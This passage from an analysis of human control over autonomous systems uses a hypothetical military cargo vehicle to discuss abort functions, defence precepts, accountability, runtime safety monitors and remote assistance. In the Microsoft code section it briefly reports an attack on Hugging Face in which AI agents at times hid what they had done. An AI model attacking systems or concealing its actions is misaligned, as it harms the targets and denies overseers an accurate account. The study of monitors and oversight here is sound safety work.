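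OSP-10 calls for a simpler and more robust abort function, separate from the AI software so that it works even if that software would otherwise prevent the system from stopping. The abort may also need its own command path, since a single failure could otherwise disable both it and the normal controls. On the cargo vehicle, sending the stop command over the ordinary data link to the driving computer would be a poor design, because the command would have no effect if the computer froze. A better design would send a signal over a second radio to a relay that cuts the motor and applies the brakes. However, an intruder could use the second radio to stop the vehicle in a dangerous place, and the guide tells designers to consider such attacks.

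OSP-11 concerns learning mode, a state in which a system can change its own decision logic. Engineers validate only the logic they tested, so if the system keeps learning in service, the changes nullify that validation and the operator is supervising an untested system. Switching learning back on can also change the system's behaviour in unknown ways. OSP-11 does not help with a system like the cargo vehicle, which learns only at the supplier's premises and receives the result as an update. A companion design precept, DSP-13, is more relevant to that case because it recommends that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it.

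Under DSP-8, an aborted system should stop its current task, move to a safe state and alert whoever is in control. It does not have to halt. In one example, a drone flying a fixed pattern meets another aircraft, and the abort sends it to a different waypoint. The guide also requires that operators be able to abort a machine individually if it does not respond to a command sent to its whole group. The cargo operator therefore needs a stop button for each vehicle as well as one for all four.

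### What "appropriate and feasible" excuses

Whether OSP-9 and OSP-10 support refusing a system depends on their qualifiers. In explaining OSP-9, the Department of Defense acknowledges that there may be situations or environments in which an operator cannot take over. A programme can therefore follow the guide and still produce a system that nobody can control at certain moments. The phrase "as feasible" in OSP-9 suggests doing as much as possible, and the department's explanation does call for control "to the greatest extent possible". OSP-10 instead says "if feasible", which allows the abort to be omitted altogether.

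The cargo vehicle shows what "feasible" and "appropriate" each cover. There is no radio link between the hangars, so an abort is not feasible there until someone puts up a mast. On the foggy bend the command works, but stopping in the path of lorries may not be appropriate. Neither word clearly covers the case of the soldier who steps out eight metres ahead. The operator has the ability to abort the mission but cannot use it in time, so a reviewer who reads the precept literally could mark it as satisfied.

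Elsewhere, the guide makes the timeliness of the takeover and abort controls subject to human factors guidance. Another precept, OSP-1, recommends that whoever is in control have adequate information for safe operation. One of its examples is ensuring enough time to regain control of a ground vehicle after civilians enter a robotic convoy's path. A reviewer who applied that example to the cargo vehicle would ask for the stopping calculation, but the guide doesn't specify how many seconds are enough or give a test for deciding.

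DSP-8 recommends an abort function without saying "if feasible", but an operator need not be the one who triggers it. Under the guide, a system should also detect its own internal faults and be able to abort, so a vehicle between the hangars could have an abort function that no person can reach. The precepts as a whole make operator control the normal expectation but let a programme explain why it is missing. Anyone who holds the strict view would have to delete the qualifiers, and some systems that the department now fields might then fail to meet the precepts.

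### Proposals from 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, would put part of this view into law if enacted. It would require the Secretary of Defense to deploy autonomous weapons and AI so that human operators keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. The clause does not qualify this requirement with a word such as "feasible". Personnel would also have to monitor deployed autonomous weapons consistently, and a senior official would have to verify, before prototyping and again before fielding, that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

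The bill's exceptions limit its requirements much as the word "feasible" limits those in the precepts. The bill exempts unarmed platforms, including autonomous ones, so it would not cover an American cargo vehicle. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical attacks or attacks by many missiles at once, the situations in which a person has least time to act.

Another exception contradicts the case for refusal by letting the Secretary field a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary would first have to review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives with continuous human supervision. The Secretary would also have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The sponsors evidently expect that supervision will sometimes make a weapon less safe.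 They allow no such comparison for nuclear weapons. The department could not use AI for the decision to launch one unless another statute provided otherwise.

Outside defence, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house AI models on 14 September 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. If a model delegates work to other AI agents, those agents must also obey shutdown instructions. The models must keep their reasoning visible and may not expand their goals on their own. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, which addresses the worry that AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman,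 who runs Microsoft's AI division, called a July attack on the software platform Hugging Face "a warning shot". About 700 OpenAI agents carried out the attack and at times tried to hide what they had done.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct has not yet shaped any model. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public comment before revising it.

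The code mainly concerns the last of the seven steps that an operator control needs, the system's response to a command. Visible reasoning would also help with two earlier steps, the cue and the diagnosis. None of this gives a person the time or attention to send the command, so an agent that obeys every shutdown instruction can still do a lot of damage in the minutes before anyone notices.

### Responsibility without the power to act

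The main objection to these rules is that an organisation can comply by appointing an operator who cannot do the job. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gave this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

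This could happen on the base if the safety case lists "operator stops vehicle" as a control and a vehicle then hits a mechanic. Investigators might find that the operator had 1.4 seconds to act but was helping another vehicle. The records would show a working stop button, a trained operator and no stop command. Unless somebody works out whether the operator could have responded in time, the operator would look negligent, and the supplier and the duty holder would have less reason to change the vehicle.

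Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about government software in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green compared what 41 policies expected of human overseers with the evidence on how people use algorithms, and found that people mostly could not perform the functions the policies assigned to them. Green argued that the policies did harm because the promise of oversight made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for them. Most of these policies concerned decisions about people, such as bail or benefits, where an official has minutes or days to decide. The cargo operator has less time, though a person in the road is much easier to recognise than a flawed risk score.

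A supporter of refusal can reply that the objection applies to nominal controls, while supporters require usable ones. If the operator cannot stop the vehicle in time, the duty holder should refuse the system. The moral crumple zone appears when the organisation goes ahead anyway and lists the operator as a control. Green's own remedy is compatible with this reply. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both before adoption. For the cargo vehicle, that evidence could come from surprise trials with a dummy in the road, late in an ordinary shift.

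A strict test of usability would also rule out systems that most people consider safe. No driver can overrule an airbag in the fraction of a second before it inflates, yet few people would refuse to have one fitted. A supporter of the test could answer that engineers can specify when an airbag should inflate and test it against that specification, whereas nobody can do the same for recognising people. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the case for refusing a system depend on how well engineers can establish what its learned component will do. If they could bound the component's behaviour by other means, the lack of usable operator controls would matter less.

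The accountability argument also fails to show that a system without usable operator controls should be rejected. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as preserving human responsibility even when no operator has direct and constant control, with roles defined for people throughout the system's life. The duty holder is accountable whether or not there is a stop button, so a base could have an accountable officer for a vehicle that no operator can stop. That accountability would not protect the soldiers beside the leaking tanker, who need something to stop the vehicle before it reaches the fuel.

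## The view that machine safeguards can take the operator's place

Supporters of machine safeguards would leave the emergency stop to the vehicle. When a soldier steps out eight metres ahead, the brakes have to come on within about 0.9 seconds, which is too little time for someone watching four screens. A laser scanner wired directly to the brakes might react in 0.2 seconds, and the vehicle would then stop in a little over 4 metres. The scanner does not get tired, and it also works between the hangars because it needs no radio link.

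A safeguard like this can also be simple. Recognising a person takes a trained model that nobody can fully specify, but the scanner only has to measure a distance and compare it with a limit to prevent a collision. Engineers can write that rule down, inspect the code and test it with posts, walls and dummies. If the safeguard is reliable enough, the duty holder can accept a camera system that sometimes makes mistakes.

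The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s takes over from the pilot only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the recovery maneuver as a predefined roll and pull. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft but uses this kind of system as an example. It classes the pilot as the "unassured function", because a pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated and unable to react to a warning.

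Another argument for safeguards is that they can stay the same when the system is updated. ASTM intends its approach to let manufacturers upgrade a complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The cargo vehicle's supplier could then retrain the camera system every month without changing the scanner and brakes the base had approved. An operator, by contrast, would have to relearn how the vehicle behaves after each update.

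### How a safety monitor works

A safety monitor is a simpler, more trusted component that watches a machine-learning component and triggers a recovery action. On the cargo vehicle, the camera system and driving software would normally control the motor and brakes. Checks called guards would look for signs of trouble several times a second. If a guard found one, a switch would disconnect the driving software and connect a recovery controller. Bloomfield and colleagues divide guards into environment, health and behaviour guards.

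An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the learned component. Some of these checks are easy. A photocell can tell whether it is too dark to fly a drone, and a visibility sensor could detect fog on the cargo vehicle's route. Subtler changes, such as an unfamiliar uniform, are harder to measure. One method trains a neural network to output a confidence value c along with its prediction P. During training, the software scores this blend instead of the raw prediction:

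cP + (1 − c)T

Here T is the correct answer. Suppose an object is a person, so T is 1, but the network gives that a probability of 0.2. With c at 0.5, the blend is 0.6, which scores better than 0.2. A low c also incurs a penalty, so the network learns to lower it mainly for inputs on which it is likely to be wrong. Because c is not a probability, engineers have to run tests to find the value below which the vehicle should stop, and repeat them whenever the supplier updates the model. This guard therefore lacks some of the scanner's advantage.

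A health guard examines the state of the learned component. For example, it can make many slightly altered copies of an image, changing mostly the features that influenced the answer, and count how often the answer stays the same. If only 60 of 100 altered pictures of the kneeling mechanic still come out as "crate", this method gives a confidence of 60%, even if the camera system reported 97%. The method works on any model, but running all the copies may take too long for a moving vehicle.

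A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed limits. It could stop the cargo vehicle if the vehicle exceeded walking pace near the workshop, or lost track of a pedestrian who was two metres away a moment earlier. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that such a guard is not feasible for complex behaviour with no clear limits.

Recovery actions range from briefly correcting course or slowing down to stopping temporarily or abandoning the trip. Bloomfield and colleagues use conventional software for these actions and keep machine learning out of the guards in their example, so that engineers can verify both with established methods. A monitor can also intervene without taking over completely. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which covers satellites, distinguishes a hard switch to a backup controller from an optimisation-based filter, which adjusts the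 original command to keep the system safe.

### Run-time assurance and deterministic checkpoints

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because the system checks a function while it runs instead of relying only on evidence from its development. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, traces the idea to work on control systems in 1998. It also cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who described the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity".

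F3269 adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and recovery functions. The input manager checks data before the other parts use it, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees. The designer sets two limits. Crossing the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, activates a recovery function, and crossing the outer one means the safeguard has failed. Between the two limits, the recovery function may bring the system back inside the threshold and return control, or it may keep control and hold the system where it is.

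The gap between the limits must leave enough time to recover. *SOTER* (2018), which describes a framework for programming robots, gives an exact rule. The monitor checks the system at intervals of Δ and switches to the safe controller if the system could leave the safe region within 2Δ, whatever the other controller does. The rule uses two intervals because one may pass before the next check, and the safe controller then needs time to take effect.

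For the cargo vehicle, the safe region could be every situation where it can still stop before reaching the nearest solid object. Stopping from 20 km/h takes about 3.1 metres. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle could travel another 1.1 metres in two check intervals (2Δ), so recovery has to start when a stationary object is 4.2 metres away. With a check every second, that distance grows to about 14 metres, so the vehicle would brake for almost everyone on the base.

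F3269 also requires designers to work out where the safeguard applies, which it calls coverage:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

D_RF is the set of operating points at which at least one recovery function can keep the system safe, and D_M is the set at which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Coverage is the overlap. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must close any gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or prohibit operation there. F3269 is an aviation standard, but the same test is informative for the cargo vehicle, here with a laser scanner, a visibility sensor and a recovery controller that can only stop:

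| Situation | Can a guard detect it in time? | Does stopping make the vehicle safe? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic between the hangars | Yes, with the scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Soldier steps out 8 metres ahead | Yes, with the scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Fog on the blind bend | Yes, with the visibility sensor | No, lorries may hit it | No |
| Fuel across the road | No, the puddle is flat | Yes, if it stops short of the fuel | No |

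The safeguard works in the two cases where the operator had too little time or no radio link. It does not help at the bend, where stopping is the wrong response, and it cannot detect the fuel.

The bend might be manageable if the vehicle made its decision earlier. The Department of Defense guide uses the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where an operator or software reviews an autonomous system's planned actions. Under supervised autonomy, the reviewer may step in, while under semi-autonomy the system needs the reviewer's approval to continue. The guide cites the 2017 edition of F3269 as one way to build such a checkpoint. If the checkpoint is deterministic software, engineers can verify it even though they cannot verify the software it reviews.

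The team could put a checkpoint at the last lay-by before the bend. If the visibility sensor detected fog, the vehicle would wait there, out of the way of lorries. An operator could also do the review, since a parked vehicle can wait several minutes for an answer. The checkpoint would not help if the fog arrived after the vehicle left the lay-by.

Run-time assurance can include people. ASTM allows a human to act as a recovery function, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot with the pilot as a second backup. But the ASTM standard F3269 requires designers to account for all delays from sensor input to completed recovery. The earlier stopping calculation would therefore also apply to a remote operator used as a backup.

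### Finding a region that is both safe and useful

Bloomfield and colleagues ask two questions about whether a monitor is feasible. Can the team identify a region of operation that is safe and effective, and that is easier to assure than the learned component? And can the system detect that it is leaving that region and recover?

A region can easily be safe without being useful. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) reports tests of a learned drone controller in narrow mazes. Before training, every flight without the safety filter hit a wall. With the filter, no flight hit a wall, but none reached its goal. Adding the filter only at deployment can also keep the drone from finishing. In an unfamiliar maze, a controller trained with the filter reached the goal, while one that received it only at deployment stopped the drone partway.

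The cargo vehicle could have a similar problem near the workshop. If people are constantly within 4.2 metres of it, a scanner set to that distance would keep it from moving. Slowing to 5 km/h would reduce the distance to about half a metre but make the trip longer. The team can then describe the region with a speed and a distance, both easy to measure.

Other tasks can't be described so simply. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor may have to make decisions under uncertainty, which could itself require machine learning. Assuring the monitor would then be at least as hard as assuring the function it protects. A monitor that has to judge whether a soldier beside the road is about to cross would probably have this problem.

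### How well monitors detect missed objects

In the 2021 report, Bloomfield and colleagues cited a tracker that followed 41% of pedestrians and lost 19% over 20 consecutive frames, and a detector that found 87% of traffic lights. These figures are now useful mainly for explaining why the report's engineers wanted monitors, since they are a poor guide to current detectors. More recent work has measured the monitors themselves, and the results varied greatly depending on what the monitors had to detect.

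Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a behaviour guard in a driving simulator. Its rule required that once the detector had classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it keep reporting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A tool turned the rule into monitoring code. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the guard caught 29 of those failures. In one, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the guard reacted because a pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared. The guard raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

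The detection rate of 93.5% probably overstates the monitor's performance, because Yang and Wang counted failures using the same rule that the monitor enforced. With only 31 failures, the true rate for such scenarios could also plausibly be from about 79% to 99%. The false-alarm rate is similarly uncertain, and Yang and Wang calculate that it could be as high as 3.6% of ordinary drives. If the cargo vehicles made 40 trips a day, that would mean more than one needless stop a day.

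Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, gave a health guard a harder task, using recordings from real roads. Their monitor had to recognise when a lidar detector had missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. It never saw the correct answers during use. Instead, the best version summarised the detector's internal activity in 1,920 numbers per frame and looked for patterns over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. The test set had 6,019 frames, and the detector had missed something in 918 of them. Raising the share of these errors that the monitor caught also raised the number of false alarms:

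| Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | about 1,220 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | about 3,270 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | about 3,870 |

At the 90% setting, the monitor would sound an alarm in about two-thirds of frames, and four in five alarms would be false. A cargo vehicle that stopped for every alarm would hardly move. A guard based on the detector's own confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with errors tended to contain more objects, which raised their top scores.

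These figures may overstate the danger, because a lorry missed at 45 metres counts as an error, and so does a pedestrian whom the detector places more than 3 metres from the true position. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a low-cost supervisory signal and do not claim that it could assure safety on its own. It might be good enough to make a vehicle slow down, which is less disruptive than stopping.

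The two results may differ because it is fairly easy for a monitor to detect when a pedestrian the detector has already found disappears from its output, but much harder to detect a person the detector never found, such as the mechanic who was kneeling when the vehicle came round the corner. For that case, the cargo vehicle would do better to rely on the scanner, which does not depend on the detector.

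False alarms can be dangerous. Yang and Wang give the example of a car that brakes suddenly on a clear highway. If the cargo vehicle did this on the base, a lorry might be close behind. F3269 therefore recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate. The detection rate the cargo vehicle needs depends on how much risk remains after its other controls.

### When the recovery action falls short

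An alarm is useful only if the response to it works, and some trials do not test the response. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports promising results for two monitors on automated vehicles. One compares different perception models, and the other checks for unfamiliar scenes. But the evaluation was qualitative and did not include the automatic switch to the backup system.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) did include the response to faults, and found it weaker than detection. The study analysed 30 failed driving episodes with randomly introduced faults. The fallback activated in all 30 but was not enough to prevent failure. Traffic was dense in 21 of them, while late or missing detection of the mission fault contributed to only 9. Because the analysis covers only failures, it does not show how often the fallback succeeded.

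Overriding a learned controller can also interrupt manoeuvres it performs well. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two safeguards for small drones that had learned to keep apart, when satellite navigation was unreliable. One overrode any action that broke a safety condition for the next step and brought no measurable improvement. The learned avoidance manoeuvres took several steps, and the override kept cutting them short. The other safeguard left the actions alone but gave the drones' software a worst-case estimate of the situation, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90%.

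This result counts against the argument that a safeguard should be simple and separate. The successful version worked by giving the learned software better information, so safety still depended on how that software reacted. Engineers could not verify that safety by inspecting the safeguard alone.

A learned controller can also work against the safeguard. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), a filter changed the commands to a fixed-wing drone only when they would have taken it beyond its flight limits. Unless the engineers compensated for these changes, the learned part of the controller treated them as errors and corrected more strongly, which could make the aircraft less stable.

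For some tasks, no recovery action leads to a safe state. The Department of Defense defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the operating mode and environment, so a response that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo aircraft that ends its flight if it crosses a virtual boundary. Ending the flight is reasonable over empty countryside, because it keeps the aircraft away from populated areas, but over a city it could kill people. The safeguard therefore works only with a limit on where the aircraft may fly.

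### Errors that pass the guards

A learned component can be wrong without crossing any limit. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a monitor may miss a sudden swing in the component's output if every value stays within the allowed region. The cargo vehicle might be allowed to pass a crate at full speed with a metre to spare. If the camera system labels the kneeling mechanic as a crate, the speed and clearance are both within limits, but the mechanic may stand up and step back into the vehicle's path. Yang and Wang found the same weakness in simulation. In both failures that their monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

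Yang and Wang propose adding a rule against this confusion. Their draft rule compares the label with a record of whether the object is truly a pedestrian. A simulator has this record, but a vehicle on the road does not and would need another source of information, such as a thermal camera.

Separate sources help only if they fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if each sensor still detects 90% overall and something defeats all five at once in 5% of cases, such as heavy rain or a type of object missing from all their training data, the majority vote misses about 5.1% of objects instead of 0.9%. Testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each sensor's overall detection rate is unchanged.

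A guard that shares a camera or training pictures with the component it checks has the same weaknesses. Low sun would blind both, and both might fail to recognise a new uniform. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using different types of input and running the guards on a separate computer. If some dependence remains, they want the safety case to justify it and to reflect it in the level of confidence claimed.

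Guards that enforce operating limits can fail in this way too. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) discusses a driver-assistance system approved only for motorways in daylight and good weather. If the system uses machine learning to check for fog, failing to detect it can let the system run outside those limits.

### Hazards nobody foresaw

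Critics of machine safeguards argue that a monitor covers only the hazards its designers thought of. The National Academies report supports part of this criticism. Many of these systems work in open worlds, where they will encounter new kinds of objects even within their operating limits. Novelty-detection software compares a new object with what it learned in training, so it may miss a difference in a feature that never varied in the training data. The report concludes that novelty detection is never perfect.

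Supporters can reply that operators miss unforeseen hazards too. To catch one, an operator has to be looking at the right screen, understand something they have never seen and act before the vehicle reaches it. Neither Yang and Wang nor Yatbaz and colleagues compared their monitors with a person watching the same scenes, so their results do not show which would catch more hazards.

A guard can also cover causes that nobody listed if it responds to the danger rather than to a particular cause. The scanner brakes the vehicle for a mechanic, a fallen tree or a cow because each is a solid object in the way. Its designers only had to foresee that the vehicle might hit something. The critics' point is therefore much weaker for collisions, which are the hazards that leave an operator the least time.

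It remains strong for the leaking tanker, because neither the scanner nor any other safeguard detects fuel. The team could add a vapour sensor now that someone has thought of the problem, but there will be other hazards that nobody has thought of. Hazards like the fuel leak may also develop over minutes, giving a person a realistic chance to help. The soldiers running from the tanker would know of the danger before anyone in the control room, but the vehicle has no external stop button.

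## The view that operator control can be made practicable

An external stop button would let the soldiers running from the leaking tanker halt the cargo vehicle themselves, but the vehicle's designers left it out. Many of the other gaps also result from design choices that machine learning did not require: a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, four screens for one operator, no mast between the hangars and "stop" as the only command. On this view, a team should redesign the operator's job before it reports that no practicable operator control exists.

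Ordinary driving also depends on choices like these. A lorry driver can prevent many collisions partly because engineers fitted mirrors and strong brakes and authorities set low speed limits near schools, where drivers need time to react to children. Small improvements can also have a large combined effect. If each of the seven steps worked 99% of the time instead of 95%, the chance that all seven work would rise from about 70% to about 93%.

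The ALARP test also supports this view. If a cheap button or a lower speed limit would make the control work, the team has to consider the cost of that change and cannot cite the present design as the reason the control is impracticable.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, suggest why teams miss such changes. They studied how the US Navy could certify weapons that contain machine learning, and note that not all designers appreciate how much a user and an algorithm should depend on each other. Some therefore give the user no way to observe, predict or direct what the algorithm does, which makes it far harder to involve a person later.

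### What an operator needs in order to be effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet to reduce risk:

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The cargo operator lacks it between the hangars, where the stop command cannot reach the vehicle.
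- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. An operator who cannot tell whether the vehicle has detected the mechanic may lack it.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on an action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
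- **Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risk. An operator who ignores doubtful moments to keep the workshop happy does not meet this condition.

An operator has to meet all four conditions, but only as far as the situation requires. A person beside a factory robot may need only a stop button and a clear view. Sterz and colleagues also count hitting that button by reflex as a real decision, so an operator can meet their conditions without having time to reflect.

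They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An operator who had 1.4 seconds to act while helping another vehicle would probably fail at least one of them, and so would not be morally responsible for the collision, whatever the job description says. (Legal responsibility can differ, as Sterz and colleagues point out.)

Gaube and colleagues build on this account in their 2026 framework by separating the overseer's ability to act, which they call oversight capability, from the usefulness of the action. Oversight capability depends on whether the overseer has the authority and skill to intervene, is willing to do so, understands the situation correctly and can coordinate with others who share the job.

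They call the second intervention feasibility, which means that an action is available, fits the situation and addresses the risk. Feasibility depends on how often people have to intervene, how much time, effort and money that takes, and how much it harms reputation. It also depends on how urgent the situation is, what harm could follow from inaction or the wrong action, and which policies apply.

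This distinction helps a team choose what to change. On the foggy bend, even a capable operator has no feasible intervention, because stopping would leave the vehicle in the path of lorries, so more training would not help. If a sergeant must approve every stop of a vehicle carrying fuel, stopping may be feasible on an open road, but the operator lacks the authority to do it. The base could fix that by changing its standing orders.

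### Which step each measure repairs

Most of the measures that supporters propose help with one or two of the seven steps from cue to response:

| Measure | Step it mainly helps | Example on the cargo vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | All of them, by allowing more time | A limit of 3 m/s where people walk |
| Earlier warnings | Cue and attention | A buzzer for a solid object that the camera system has not labelled |
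| Uncertainty display | Diagnosis | A screen that shows "person or crate" instead of "crate" |
| Pausing for approval | Attention and decision | The vehicle waits in a lay-by until the operator answers |
| Separate stop path | Command path | A second radio that works when the driving computer has frozen |
| Fewer vehicles per person | Attention | Two screens instead of four |
| Training and drills | Diagnosis and decision | Practice with recordings of missed detections |

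If a sensor can detect a problem early, the vehicle could brake without an operator. An operator is more useful when the warning is too unreliable to control the brakes, as with the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested. The operator might dismiss most of its false alarms at a glance, but after a few hundred might also dismiss a real alarm.

Uncertainty displays help only if the camera system's confidence scores are lower when it is wrong, which is not guaranteed. Sterz and colleagues report that adding confidence scores has helped inconsistently.

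Pausing for approval removes the time pressure if the vehicle can wait somewhere safe. Nagy and Miller describe a hypothetical truck that drops off two delivery robots, which a user supervises on a screen. The user can take manual control, cancel a delivery, abort the operation or replace a learned recognition function with a conventional one. When a robot's vision system identifies the customer, the user checks the match by eye. They concede that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, and that someone may then have to accept the risk.

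They also warn that final approval is "meaningless" if the user does not know enough to judge the algorithm's answer. A message that read "Fog ahead. Proceed?" would not give the cargo operator enough information to judge. A picture from a fixed camera on the bend would give the operator a reason to answer yes or no.

Reducing the number of vehicles per person means paying for a second operator on each shift if the fleet stays the same size. It may also let operators' attention drift further, because someone who watches two reliable vehicles has even less to do than someone who watches four. Surprise drills could counter this by giving the operator something to find. According to Sterz and colleagues, training that exposes people to a system's errors can help them spot such errors later, though this benefit has been inconsistent too.

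Authority and response also need changes. The base could give every operator standing permission to stop any vehicle, and not punish needless stops. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they override a system may hold back when they cannot easily explain their doubts. To improve the response, the base could give the operator a second command that sends the vehicle to the next lay-by, which would be much safer than stopping on the bend.

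### The stopping test at a lower speed

Speed is the easiest measure to check with arithmetic. At 5 metres per second, the cargo vehicle needed 20.6 metres to stop for a mechanic 20 metres away. At 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), with the same 3.5-second delay and the same braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needs:

3 × 3.5 + 3²/(2 × 4) = 10.5 + 1.1 = 11.6 metres

The vehicle now stops with more than 8 metres to spare. The lower speed also makes the control usable on wet grass, but not when the operator is busy with another vehicle:

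| Situation | Total delay | Distance needed at 5 m/s | Distance needed at 3 m/s | Stops within 20 m at 3 m/s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3.5 s | 20.6 m | 11.6 m | Yes |
| Operator is already watching this screen | 2.5 s | 15.6 m | 8.6 m | Yes |
| Operator is busy with another vehicle | 6.5 s | 35.6 m | 20.6 m | No |
| Wet grass halves the braking | 3.5 s | 23.8 m | 12.8 m | Yes |

The speed limit makes deliveries slower. A trip of 1.5 kilometres takes 5 minutes at 5 metres per second and 8 minutes 20 seconds at 3 metres per second. If people walk on only 300 metres of the route, the base could apply the limit only there, which would add 40 seconds to each trip. It would be hard to argue that this delay is grossly disproportionate to the risk of hitting someone.

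The calculation assumes, however, that the operator starts to react when the mechanic is 20 metres away. The vehicle usually brakes at 10 metres, and the basic case needs 11.6 metres even at the lower speed, so an operator who waits for the vehicle to brake by itself would still be too late.

A lower speed and a warning sound could together solve this. If the warning cut the time to notice the problem from 2 seconds to 1, the slower vehicle would need 8.6 metres to stop and would stop in time. The team would have to keep the normal braking point at 10 metres, even though a slower vehicle could safely brake later. Without a warning, the speed would have to fall to about 2.6 metres per second, or to about 2.1 metres per second for the soldier who steps out eight metres ahead. The lower of these speeds is not much faster than a brisk walk.

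### Remote driving and remote assistance

A base could also give the operator more to do than press "stop". Companies that run driverless vehicles use two main forms of remote help:

| | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Answers questions, or suggests or approves a plan |
| Who has to avoid a collision | Mainly the remote driver | The vehicle |
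| What the link must provide | Continuous video and commands with a short, steady delay | An up-to-date view and an answer, for which the vehicle can often wait |
| What California requires | A dedicated permit | A valid driver's licence |

California adopted its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state had first proposed a dedicated permit for both roles but kept it only for remote drivers, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules also require training for both groups, Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports.

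There is no federal standard for remote assistance. Senator Edward Markey's staff questioned seven American companies in early 2026 and published their findings that March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla said its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The other companies mostly described staff who only advise. None of the seven disclosed how often its staff intervene, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge how much the vehicles depend on remote staff.

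The average one-way delay between vehicle and assistant ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to travel back. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found none that sets a limit for assistance. At Tesla's maximum remote speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

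Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). The agents answer requests from vehicles rather than monitoring them continuously, and some of the fleet is presumably parked at any given time, so the ratio does not show that one person can watch 43 vehicles. Nobody would be watching if a vehicle failed to detect that it needed help.

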